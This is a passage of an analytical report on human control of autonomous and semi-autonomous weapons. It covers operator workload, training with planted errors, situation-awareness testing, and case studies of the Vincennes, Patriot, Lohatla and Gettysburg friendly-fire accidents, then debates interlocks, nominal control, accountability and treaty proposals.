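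A single ratio of drones to operators is misleading because the operator's workload changes during a mission. One operator might supervise four drones while they search but only one while it attacks. The other three would have their weapons set to safe, or a colleague would take them over. Testers should check the ratio for the busiest minute a mission could plausibly involve, rather than for an average hour.

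The display also affects the ratio. In the experiment on groups of robots, a display of the collectives promoted transparency better than one that showed individual robots. Showing a swarm as one symbol saves the operator a lot of attention, but it can hide a single drone that has drifted toward a village, so the display should highlight drones that stray from the group.

Giving an operator very few tasks has risks too. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* summarizes research in which performance peaks at moderate workload. An operator with one drone over an empty road may need an extra task, preferably one that keeps her looking at the road.

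### Training with failures

The Department of Defense requires the military services to certify that operators are trained to use appropriate judgment. It also requires periodic reviews of training, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do. The department's Precepts Guide similarly calls for requirements after testing to include training on a system's capabilities and limitations.

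Operators learn these limits better by seeing the software fail than by hearing a lecture. If it mislabels one vehicle in 200, an operator will see an average of one error in 200 recommendations. In a simulator, instructors can plant an error in every tenth recommendation, so she will see 20 errors in the same number. She can learn what a wrong label looks like in dust, at dusk or when two vehicles pass each other. She should also practice with frozen video, a decoy and a tracker that switches vehicles without alerting her.

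If the errors are always fuel trucks, though, she may learn to suspect only fuel trucks. If one recommendation in ten is wrong in training, she may also reject too many good ones afterward. Instructors can reduce this second risk by telling her the real error rate and ending the course with sessions that match it.

Herrmann suggests that users can also learn by experimenting with the automation. In his example, the operator of an industrial plant has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning about the current one to find out whether the prediction is right. A weapon crew can't do this on a mission, but in a simulator they can lower the software's threshold for a match and see it label ordinary trucks as launchers. Crews also need regular sessions with the tracker switched off to maintain their manual skills.

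The same requirements should cover rest, because an operator who uses a display well in the first hour may miss events on it by the fourth. A program can measure the share of events operators detect in each hour and use it to set the length of a watch. If the rate falls from 95% in the first hour to 90%, 85% and 80% in the next three, and the program requires at least 90%, a watch can last two hours. If each operator stands two such watches a day, staffing one seat around the clock takes six people, compared with three on eight-hour shifts. Shorter watches also mean more handovers, so the incoming operator should watch alongside the outgoing one for several minutes before taking control.

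### Measuring awareness

The simplest way to measure operators' awareness is to ask them how aware they felt. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* did this after each game with a questionnaire called SART. The method is quick, but an operator who never noticed something, such as a bus, has no reason to rate her awareness low.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, compares what operators know with what is true. Testers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions such as these:

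- How many vehicles are within 200 meters of the launcher?
- Which of them could be carrying civilians?
- Where will each of them be when the missile arrives?

The questions follow the three levels of awareness, and testers check the answers against the simulator's records. If operators answer the first question correctly 90% of the time and the third only 50%, the display shows the present well but gives too little help with prediction. An overall score would not show this difference.

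Freezing a simulation to question operators interrupts the task, and operators who expect questions about buses will pay extra attention to buses. Testers can vary the questions and include runs without a freeze. The method also depends on asking about current facts, which Wickens and colleagues say the researchers in the nuclear plant study failed to do. An operator may know where the bus is and still approve the attack, so testers also have to measure what operators do.

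Response time is measured from the moment the bus appears until the operator withholds or cancels her consent. If five operators take 3, 3, 4, 4 and 16 seconds, their average of 6 seconds is within a 12-second limit, even though one of them responded too late. Requirements should therefore specify the share of operators who respond correctly in time. Speed alone is not enough, because the quickest way to respond to a recommendation is to approve it without looking.

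### A worked test with planted errors

Testers can measure automation bias directly by planting wrong recommendations. Suppose an operator in a simulator reviews 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 16 of those 20. Her measured catch rate is 80%.

Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. For a measured rate *p̂* in *n* trials, the Wilson method gives the 95% confidence interval as

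[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With *p̂* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. With 160 catches in 200 planted errors, it would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

If the software makes one error in 200 recommendations, an operator who catches 92% of the errors lets through one wrong recommendation in every 2,500, while an operator who catches 58% lets through about one in every 480.

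Testers also have to count how many of the 180 correct recommendations the operator rejects, because an operator who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors but fail to defend her unit.

The interval accounts only for chance in this test, not for the difference between the simulator and combat. In combat, errors would be much rarer and she would not be expecting them. People tend to miss rare things more often than common ones, so her catch rate could well be lower there. Testers could plant errors at the real rate of one in 200, but they would need 4,000 recommendations to include 20 errors. At 15 seconds each, that is almost 17 hours of testing per operator, though the long sessions would at least reveal the effects of boredom.

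Testers choose the errors used to test an operator, and an enemy may cause a kind they didn't think of. Fear or lack of sleep could also change how the operator responds. Her score doesn't measure how well her colleagues would do, so a testing program needs many operators as well as many errors.

Because real threats are rare, airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see during ordinary work. A weapon unit could similarly plant incorrect recommendations during live patrols without telling operators which ones were tests. But a planted target could distract an operator from a real one, and if she approved it, only the interlock would prevent a launch. Until engineers can show that no planted recommendation can open a barrier in the interlock, these tests should be run only in a simulator or on a drone with no live weapons.

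## What past accidents show about operators and interlocks

Accident investigations show how crews and safeguards perform under pressures a simulator can't fully reproduce. In three of the four cases, air-defense crews shot down friendly or civilian aircraft they believed were attacking. In the fourth, an anti-aircraft gun killed friendly soldiers during an exercise.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which produced the Department of Defense report *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

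The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately. Its tapes show a steady climb along a civilian air route. The airliner was also sending a civilian code in reply to the ship's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and gets an automatic answer from a transponder on board.

The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them. The mistake about its type began with the IFF equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, and for almost 90 seconds did not adjust the range from which his equipment accepted replies. As the airliner flew toward the ship, the equipment was still accepting replies from near the airfield, and it picked up a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The operator announced an F-14. Fogarty concluded that a military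 aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Two crew members remembered figures very different from the recorded ones.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
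| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The first and last memories are from the same operator, who remembered the airliner descending 4,200 feet when it had actually climbed 4,550 feet. Another man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traced to 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling.

Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit that expectation. Fogarty also thought that a crew member might have confused range with altitude. Whatever the cause, the crew got the altitude wrong even though the machine's altitude data were correct, which is the reverse of automation bias.

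The captain, Will Rogers, was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The ship's large displays could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on his air-defense adviser. The adviser passed on reports of a rapid descent without checking the console in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing.

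None of the safeguards corrected the mistake:

- **Radio warnings.** The ship warned the aircraft repeatedly on military and civilian distress frequencies. Fogarty thought that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also failed to make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.
- **A superior's agreement.** Rogers told the regional commander that he intended to engage an F-14. The commander agreed but told him to warn it first. He had no usable data link to check the identification, so his approval rested on the same mistake as the captain's.
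- **Dissent.** One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. Aboard the USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, the captain had judged that the aircraft was no threat, but the published timeline does not show him telling Vincennes.
- **Delay.** Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 away. At roughly 380 knots, this gained him about a minute and a half. His adviser did not use the time to check the altitude.

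The last safeguard was the manual firing procedure. Rogers had to turn a firing key, and he did so after hearing that the aircraft was descending. The missile system supervisor asked for confirmation of the order to engage, received it, and pressed a button marked "FIRING AUTHORIZE". These steps protect against a stray command or a misheard order, and nothing in the published account suggests that they malfunctioned. They correctly established that the captain wanted to fire, but they did not require anyone to confirm the aircraft's altitude first.

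The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report had settled the issue. The aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered warnings, and even at 13,000 feet it was low enough to attack. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. This supports Crist's view, although nobody can know what Rogers would have done.

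Fogarty recommended that the Navy reassess the large displays so they could show altitude, and that it look for a way to make the IFF queries follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted clearer warnings, a study of stress in combat, and exercises in which some incoming target drones fly like airliners. Crowe added that designers should separate crucial information from the rest so captains don't have to look back and forth between displays.

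These findings depended on the tapes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. But investigators could not extract data from the displays that Rogers and his main advisers used, so they could not reconstruct what those officers did at their consoles.

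### Patriot, 2003

The American Patriot air-defense system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. More is public about the Tornado case, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew's display marked it with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight toward them. The system queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They believed the symbol and fired in self-defense, following their rules of engagement.

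The British board of inquiry found weaknesses in nearly every safeguard that could have saved the Tornado. Patriot's software classified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Although Iraq was the only enemy, the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched those criteria. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

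Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot unit. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some failures of that kind triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot unit had not loaded the codes needed to check it.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a poor safeguard when an aircraft's transponder stops replying. A well-designed interlock blocks firing if its signal stops, but a silent transponder makes a friendly aircraft look more like an enemy. Silence counts against the aircraft because an enemy missile would not reply either, but as a result, a blown fuse in the aircraft can remove a protection that the crew on the ground relies on.

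The unit also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring unit. The board thought that with a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The board described the unit as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets.

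Aircraft routes were another safeguard. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners who wrote the procedures had not accounted for the Patriot units' positions. The crew also could not use the procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, because they did not know theirs had failed.

Little is public about the F/A-18 shootdown. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its report on Patriot's performance but kept the full report classified. The summary indicates that the system labeled one of the two aircraft an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. The Tornado was labeled an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been labeled a ballistic missile. The summary does not describe what the Patriot crew saw or believed, or how they approved the shot. In a third incident,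 an American aircraft fired on a Patriot unit. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the unit had mistakenly tracked the aircraft.

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operation "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, but Iraq did not launch a heavy attack. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Friendly aircraft made up 2 of the 11 targets that the summary describes Patriot shooting at, although Patriot crews shot down only roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

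A simple calculation shows why the ratio matters. The board put it at about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer IFF and that one in 20 flies a path that matches the software's criteria for a missile. Suppose also that every real missile does both, and that the two problems are independent in aircraft. The odds that a silent object with a missile's flight path is friendly are then

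4,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 2 to 1

The object is twice as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, even though it has failed both checks. If tighter criteria matched only one friendly aircraft in 200, the odds would be 5 to 1 in favor of a missile. These failure rates are invented, but they show why the British board's complaint about broad criteria was important. A rule that works well when there are many missiles can be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

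The British board of inquiry recommended closer coordination on the use of airspace and research into how the Tornado's IFF fails. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command added that aircrews should test their IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in exercises. It also called for protected corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air-defense systems, and more operator control, with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training.

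Giving the Patriot operators more control would not have been enough to save the Tornado's crew. The operators already had to decide whether to fire, but their display showed the wrong symbol, they received no IFF response, and they had a minute to think. Communication links and displays matter at least as much as operator control.

### Lohatla, 2007

On October 12, 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African military exercise at Lohatla and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a possible computer fault, because the gun could aim and fire under computer control, but the military's board of inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical failure.

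The public record on Lohatla is much thinner than for the other accidents, and it contains no reliable account of what the crew saw or how each safeguard performed. It does not prove that software took over the weapon, although some retellings treat this as established.

Under either explanation, the gun did something its crew had not commanded, so a better display or a more careful decision could hardly have prevented the deaths. A physical stop that keeps the barrel from swinging toward friendly troops could protect against both causes if it did not depend on the part that failed. The Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents provide much better evidence for this kind of protection.

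### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's system labeled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces had been firing from Yemen. They believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and expected the identification systems to be working.

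Those systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was out for about three hours that evening and returned roughly two hours before the shots. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults, including outdated data on the screen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. They could therefore have mistaken a missing IFF reply, caused by the ship's own equipment, for evidence about the jet. A display that showed "IFF not working" could reduce this risk.

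Other sources of information were also weak. The cruiser Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems. The crew had not taken part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the carrier's air wing had not sent its air-defense plan to every unit. Commanders then reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group.

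The final safeguards were the captain's judgment and other people's ability to stop him. Investigators found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) similarly lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, meaning subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The published accounts neither describe the firing controls nor mention any fault in them.

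At about the time of the first shot, the strike group's legal adviser saw friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who had the authority to halt the engagement, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire, according to Air Force Times. The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

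A faster cease-fire order could not have helped the first crew much, since their jet was already under attack when the warning came. It might have prevented the second launch about a minute later, but only if someone had recognized the mistake, given the order and reached the right person on the cruiser in less than a minute. An order that passes through several people can easily take longer, which is a reason to put abort controls at more than one position.

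The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain a few weeks after the accident. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and has begun 15 training initiatives. The investigation's supervisor also advised sending the report to dozens of units. These measures address the equipment and the crews. Because the recommendations are partly blacked out, outsiders can't check whether the Navy has also changed what must happen before a captain can fire.

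### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the cases by what happened to the barrier between the crew's decision and the shot.

| Accident | Firing barrier | What went wrong | Where better information existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Held, but the approval was wrong | The crew took a climbing airliner for a diving fighter | On the ship's own consoles |
| Patriot, Tornado | No sign that it failed; the approval was wrong | Software labeled the aircraft a missile, and its IFF was silent | Probably in the wider air picture that the unit lacked |
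| Patriot, F/A-18 | Unclear | Software apparently labeled the aircraft a ballistic missile | Unclear |
| Lohatla | Failed, or no effective barrier existed | The gun fired out of control | Information would not have helped |
| Gettysburg | No sign that it failed; the approval was wrong | The crew took returning jets for missiles | Elsewhere in the strike group |

In the Vincennes, Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the people who approved the shots meant to fire at the object on their displays, so a stronger interlock of the usual kind would have made no difference. Changes to the information the crews received and to the checks they had to make before approving a shot would have been more useful.

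A second approver helps only if that person has separate information. In the Vincennes case, the regional commander's agreement added little protection because he relied on the ship's mistaken report that the airliner was an F-14. The captain of the USS Sides, which tracked the aircraft on its own radar, correctly judged that it was not a threat.

The three crews relied on their systems in different ways. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong label. The Vincennes crew had correct altitude data and did not use it. On Gettysburg, people relied on identification equipment without knowing that it had failed. Training operators to trust their systems less might have helped the Patriot crew, but it could have made things worse on Vincennes. Operators need to know which information is reliable at that moment, rather than trusting or distrusting the system in general.

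Investigators also judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the time he had. The Gettysburg investigators compared the captain's decision with all the information available to him and found it wrong. By that standard, the Vincennes decision might have looked much worse, because the correct altitude was available a few feet away. Counts of "operator errors" across official reports may therefore reflect differences between investigators.

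### How far four accidents can support a general claim

The well-documented Vincennes case alone proves that a crew can take every manual firing step correctly and still kill people they never meant to attack.

In three of the four accidents, counting Patriot by its Tornado case, a person approved the wrong target. Four accidents are too few to show how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample of weapon accidents, the Wilson interval for the true share would run from 30% to 95%. They are not a random sample, because all four are famous, all killed people or destroyed an expensive aircraft, and an official body investigated each one. Militaries ran most of these investigations and could decide what to publish.

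Air defense is also overrepresented in this selection. Its crews often have a minute or less for the final decision and can be killed if they wrongly hold fire. A drone crew following a rocket launcher may have much longer and be in no personal danger, so the lessons about separate information probably transfer better than those about time pressure.

Safe engagements rarely get a public report. Fogarty's inquiry is a partial exception. It reported that in the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were commercial flights. But a challenge is only a radio warning, so these figures do not show how often a captain nearly fired before recognizing his mistake.

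Successful interlocks are even harder to count. If a barrier blocks a stray fire command, nothing launches, and the event may be recorded only in a maintenance log. The cases are therefore weak evidence of whether barriers or operators prevent more accidents. To compare them, a military would have to record blocked commands, refused approvals and aborted attacks as carefully as it records its mistakes, along with the total number of engagements.

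## What an interlock cannot guarantee

An interlock can establish that an operator approved an attack, but not that she understood what she was approving. The switch sends the same signal whether she studied the road for two minutes or pressed it out of habit. Designers can make the signal hard to send by accident, tie it to one vehicle and make it expire, but none of these measures shows what she knew.

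Human control is nominal when a person must approve each attack but lacks the information, time or authority to refuse. Outsiders can hardly tell it from real control, because both leave a complete log of valid approvals.

### How many mistakes approval lets through

Suppose targeting software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 wrong attacks through, and one who catches 30% lets 35 through. The interlock passes all of them, because each comes with valid consent. In general,

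wrong attacks = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of nominations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. She will also reject some correct nominations. If *r* is the share of correct ones she rejects,

correct targets lost = *N* × (1 − *e*) × *r*

The table compares two ways of working, with invented rejection rates.

| | Quick approval | Careful review |
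|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 30% | 80% |
| Correct nominations rejected | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong attacks | 35 | 10 |
| Correct targets lost | 19 | 95 |
| Attacks that go ahead | 966 | 865 |
| Share of those attacks that are wrong | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Careful review prevents 25 wrong attacks but loses 76 more correct targets, about three for each wrong attack prevented. It is worthwhile if a wrong attack does more than about three times as much harm as losing a correct target. A drone crew that can look at the launcher again in ten minutes loses little by refusing to attack, but for a base under missile attack, a lost target may be a missile that hits the barracks.

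More accurate software can fail to reduce the number of wrong attacks if the operator becomes less careful. Suppose engineers halve the software's errors from 50 to 25 in 1,000, but the operator then relaxes and catches only half of them instead of 80%. In that case, 12 or 13 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 10. A weapons program therefore has to measure the software's errors and the operator's catch rate together. The interlock changes neither figure; it prevents attacks that nobody approved, which this calculation leaves out.

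### When approval becomes a reflex

The catch rate is likely to fall when targets arrive faster than people can examine them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, according to *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (2026), Antena 3's Romanian account of a Guardian report. One person approving all of them without a break would have had 86 seconds per target, while twenty teams working around the clock would have had almost half an hour. The strike count doesn't measure how carefully people examined the targets, because planners may have studied many of them weeks earlier.

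The best reply to this worry is that commanders can add approvers, approve fewer attacks, or direct people's attention to the doubtful cases. Targeting experts cited by NDTV hope that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. An operator who sees the flag "school next to this building" has something specific to check, and is less likely to approve the target by reflex than if it appeared unflagged as the 400th item on a list.

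The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not report what caused the strike, so it is unclear whether a map check would have prevented it.

Commanders also have reasons not to slow down. The US joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, predicts that AI will shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it and "increase the tempo of operations". In base defense, the enemy sets the pace, which may leave only seconds for each object, however many approvers the commander wants.

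### A software change can add an autonomous mode

A semi-autonomous drone may need only a modest software change to start choosing its own targets. Stuart Russell made a similar objection to the Army's ATLAS prototype. Because the difference can lie in software alone, one of two identical-looking drones can be semi-autonomous and the other autonomous. This makes a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors can't see a drone's targeting mode.

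Hardware is the best protection against a software update that would remove the need for human consent. If the arming circuit needs a signal that only a person's switch can produce, an update to the mission software cannot bypass it. Someone would have to change the hardware, which takes longer and leaves physical evidence. The Department of Defense's review and testing rules add a procedural barrier.

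The interlock's protection ends at launch. After a software update, a loitering munition launched with the operator's consent could search for another target if it loses the original one. The interlock at the operator's desk would have worked correctly, and she would have no reason to suspect a problem until the munition hit the wrong vehicle. Only limits built into the munition and tests of each new software version protect against this.

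### Safeguards that slow crews down

If each of the five barriers in the drone's firing path is wrongly closed once in 100 missions, about one legitimate command in 20 fails. A crew that gives 200 such commands will see around ten false blocks. It may never see the interlock stop a stray command, because stray commands are rare and nothing visible happens when a barrier blocks one. The crew then experiences the interlock only as an obstacle, and people under fire look for ways to bypass obstacles.

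Most of the evidence that operators bypass interlocks comes from outside the military. Herrmann described truck drivers switching off automatic brakes that intervene unnecessarily. Weapon crews are probably tempted to do the same, but none of the published accounts of the four accidents describes a crew bypassing its interlock.

Engineers can reply that fewer false alarms would remove most of the crew's motive to override the safeguard. If each barrier wrongly stays closed only once in 1,000 missions, the crew will see about one false block in 200 commands. The display can also show which barrier is closed and why, so that the crew can fix the cause. If the system records every override, commanders can learn of a bad habit before it kills someone.

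This works for faults, but some safeguards are slow on purpose. A rule that someone must check an aircraft's altitude before the captain fires adds a few seconds every time, and better engineering can't remove all of that delay. Crews will follow the rule only if they have practiced it until it is quick and their commanders enforce it when nothing has gone wrong.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for another risk of nominal control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the machine takes the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and the organization behind it.

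An interlock that records consent can make it more likely that the operator alone is blamed for a mistaken attack. Suppose an operator has ten seconds for each incoming object, a wrong label on her screen and no second sensor. She approves an attack on a light airplane. The log records her approval and when she gave it, but does not name the engineer who chose the software's criteria, the commander who gave her four objects at once, or the official who accepted the risk.

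Organizations may even benefit from nominal control. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, who studied government algorithms, as warning that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. They also note that some rights in the European Union's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An agency may therefore escape the corresponding duties by adding a person to the process, even if that person has no influence on the decision.

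Investigators sometimes look beyond the person closest to an accident. The British board that examined the Tornado shootdown found weaknesses in Patriot's software, training and communications. After the Gettysburg accident, the Navy relieved the captain but also paid to correct faults in the ship's combat system.

The best argument for naming an approver is that someone who is responsible has a reason to look carefully. The revised targeting doctrine places that responsibility above the operator. Whatever automated tools they use, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. To apply the doctrine fairly, investigators need records of what the operator's screen displayed, how many other tasks she had and who set her workload.

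### Human control as a legal requirement

Campaigners want international law to guarantee human control. Human Rights Watch's joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the UN Security Council on November 24, 2026, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026).

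The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people, so a person would have to select any human target. It does not require a person to approve every shot. An autonomous defense that fires only at incoming missiles, for example, could remain legal within limits.

Such a ban could encourage nominal control. The joint statement defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing "rather than human input". A manufacturer could argue that a single tap on a screen counts as human input, so the ban doesn't cover its weapon. This resembles the loophole in European data law.

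The campaigners have a partial answer, because they ask for more than an approval step. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on September 1, the group endorsed four elements of human control in a draft UN text:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is legal and ethical
- limits on the scale, time, area, type of target and number of engagements
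- assurance that only a person can change the target or the mission's parameters
- a way to deactivate or neutralize the weapon

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also treats an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects where it will operate as a key part of "meaningful human control". That phrase has no agreed definition, but campaigners use it to mean control that is more than a formality.

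The accidents suggest that the extra conditions matter more than the approval. People approved the shots that hit Iran Air Flight 655, the Tornado and the Super Hornet, so a law that only required human approval would not have prevented them. In the robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants also made every final decision, yet often gave up correct answers when the robot disagreed.

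Limits on time, area and number would reduce the number of nominations and give a bus less time to reach the target. A duty to understand the weapon's effects addresses the operator's catch rate more directly, but a court would struggle to determine afterward what she had understood. Accident reports rarely include attacks that people refused, so this evidence doesn't show that approval is useless.

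### Exercising judgment earlier

Others argue that people can exercise much of their judgment before the operator becomes involved. Engineers choose what the software may do, testers find out where it fails, and commanders set the area, the hours and the kind of target. The Department of Defense's standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment is compatible with this view.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that the moment of firing is only one of the points at which people control a weapon. It cites 2015 work by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defense scholars, and connects that work with principles for design, testing, use and legal policy.

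Hepworth and colleagues call meaningful human control a limiting concept because they think it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. They prefer to extend "mission command", a leadership approach that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains an operation's purpose, sets the acceptable level of risk and describes the desired result. Subordinates decide how to achieve it.

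In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and their job is to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders. If armies treated autonomous systems somewhat like subordinates, the commander would remain accountable for the result without watching every step.

The comparison with subordinates has a serious weakness, because a drone may have only the limits that someone wrote into it, while a lieutenant also understands the purpose of the operation and the law. If she is ordered to destroy a rocket launcher and a bus drives up, she will usually hold fire, even if her orders never mentioned buses. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this in their own comparison, where they answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles.

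The Tornado shootdown is the best test of this position, and it provides evidence both for and against it. Much of what went wrong, including the software's broad criteria and the planned aircraft routes, happened before the crew saw anything on their screen. Better decisions at that stage could well have saved the aircraft. But the accident also shows that decisions made in advance can be badly suited to the conditions that follow, in this case many friendly aircraft in the air and few enemy missiles.

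The Tomahawk experiment supports the same conclusion, because the computer gave bad advice when it lacked military intelligence that the students had. Any instruction written in advance can go out of date like this, and someone then needs the information and authority to depart from it.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot who worked on the Tomahawk research, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that meaningful human control is ill-defined and may be a distraction. Time pressure, stress and missing information make people unreliable at the moment of firing, so she would require "meaningful human certification".

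A senior person certifies that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Engineers then have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack that target better than people would in similar circumstances.

Cummings bases the argument on two mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter, but that information did not reach the colleague talking to the pilots. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the shootdown. The targets were moving, the pilots had little time and nobody had planned the attack.

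In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. The review process missed the error, even though the target was a building and planners had time to check it.

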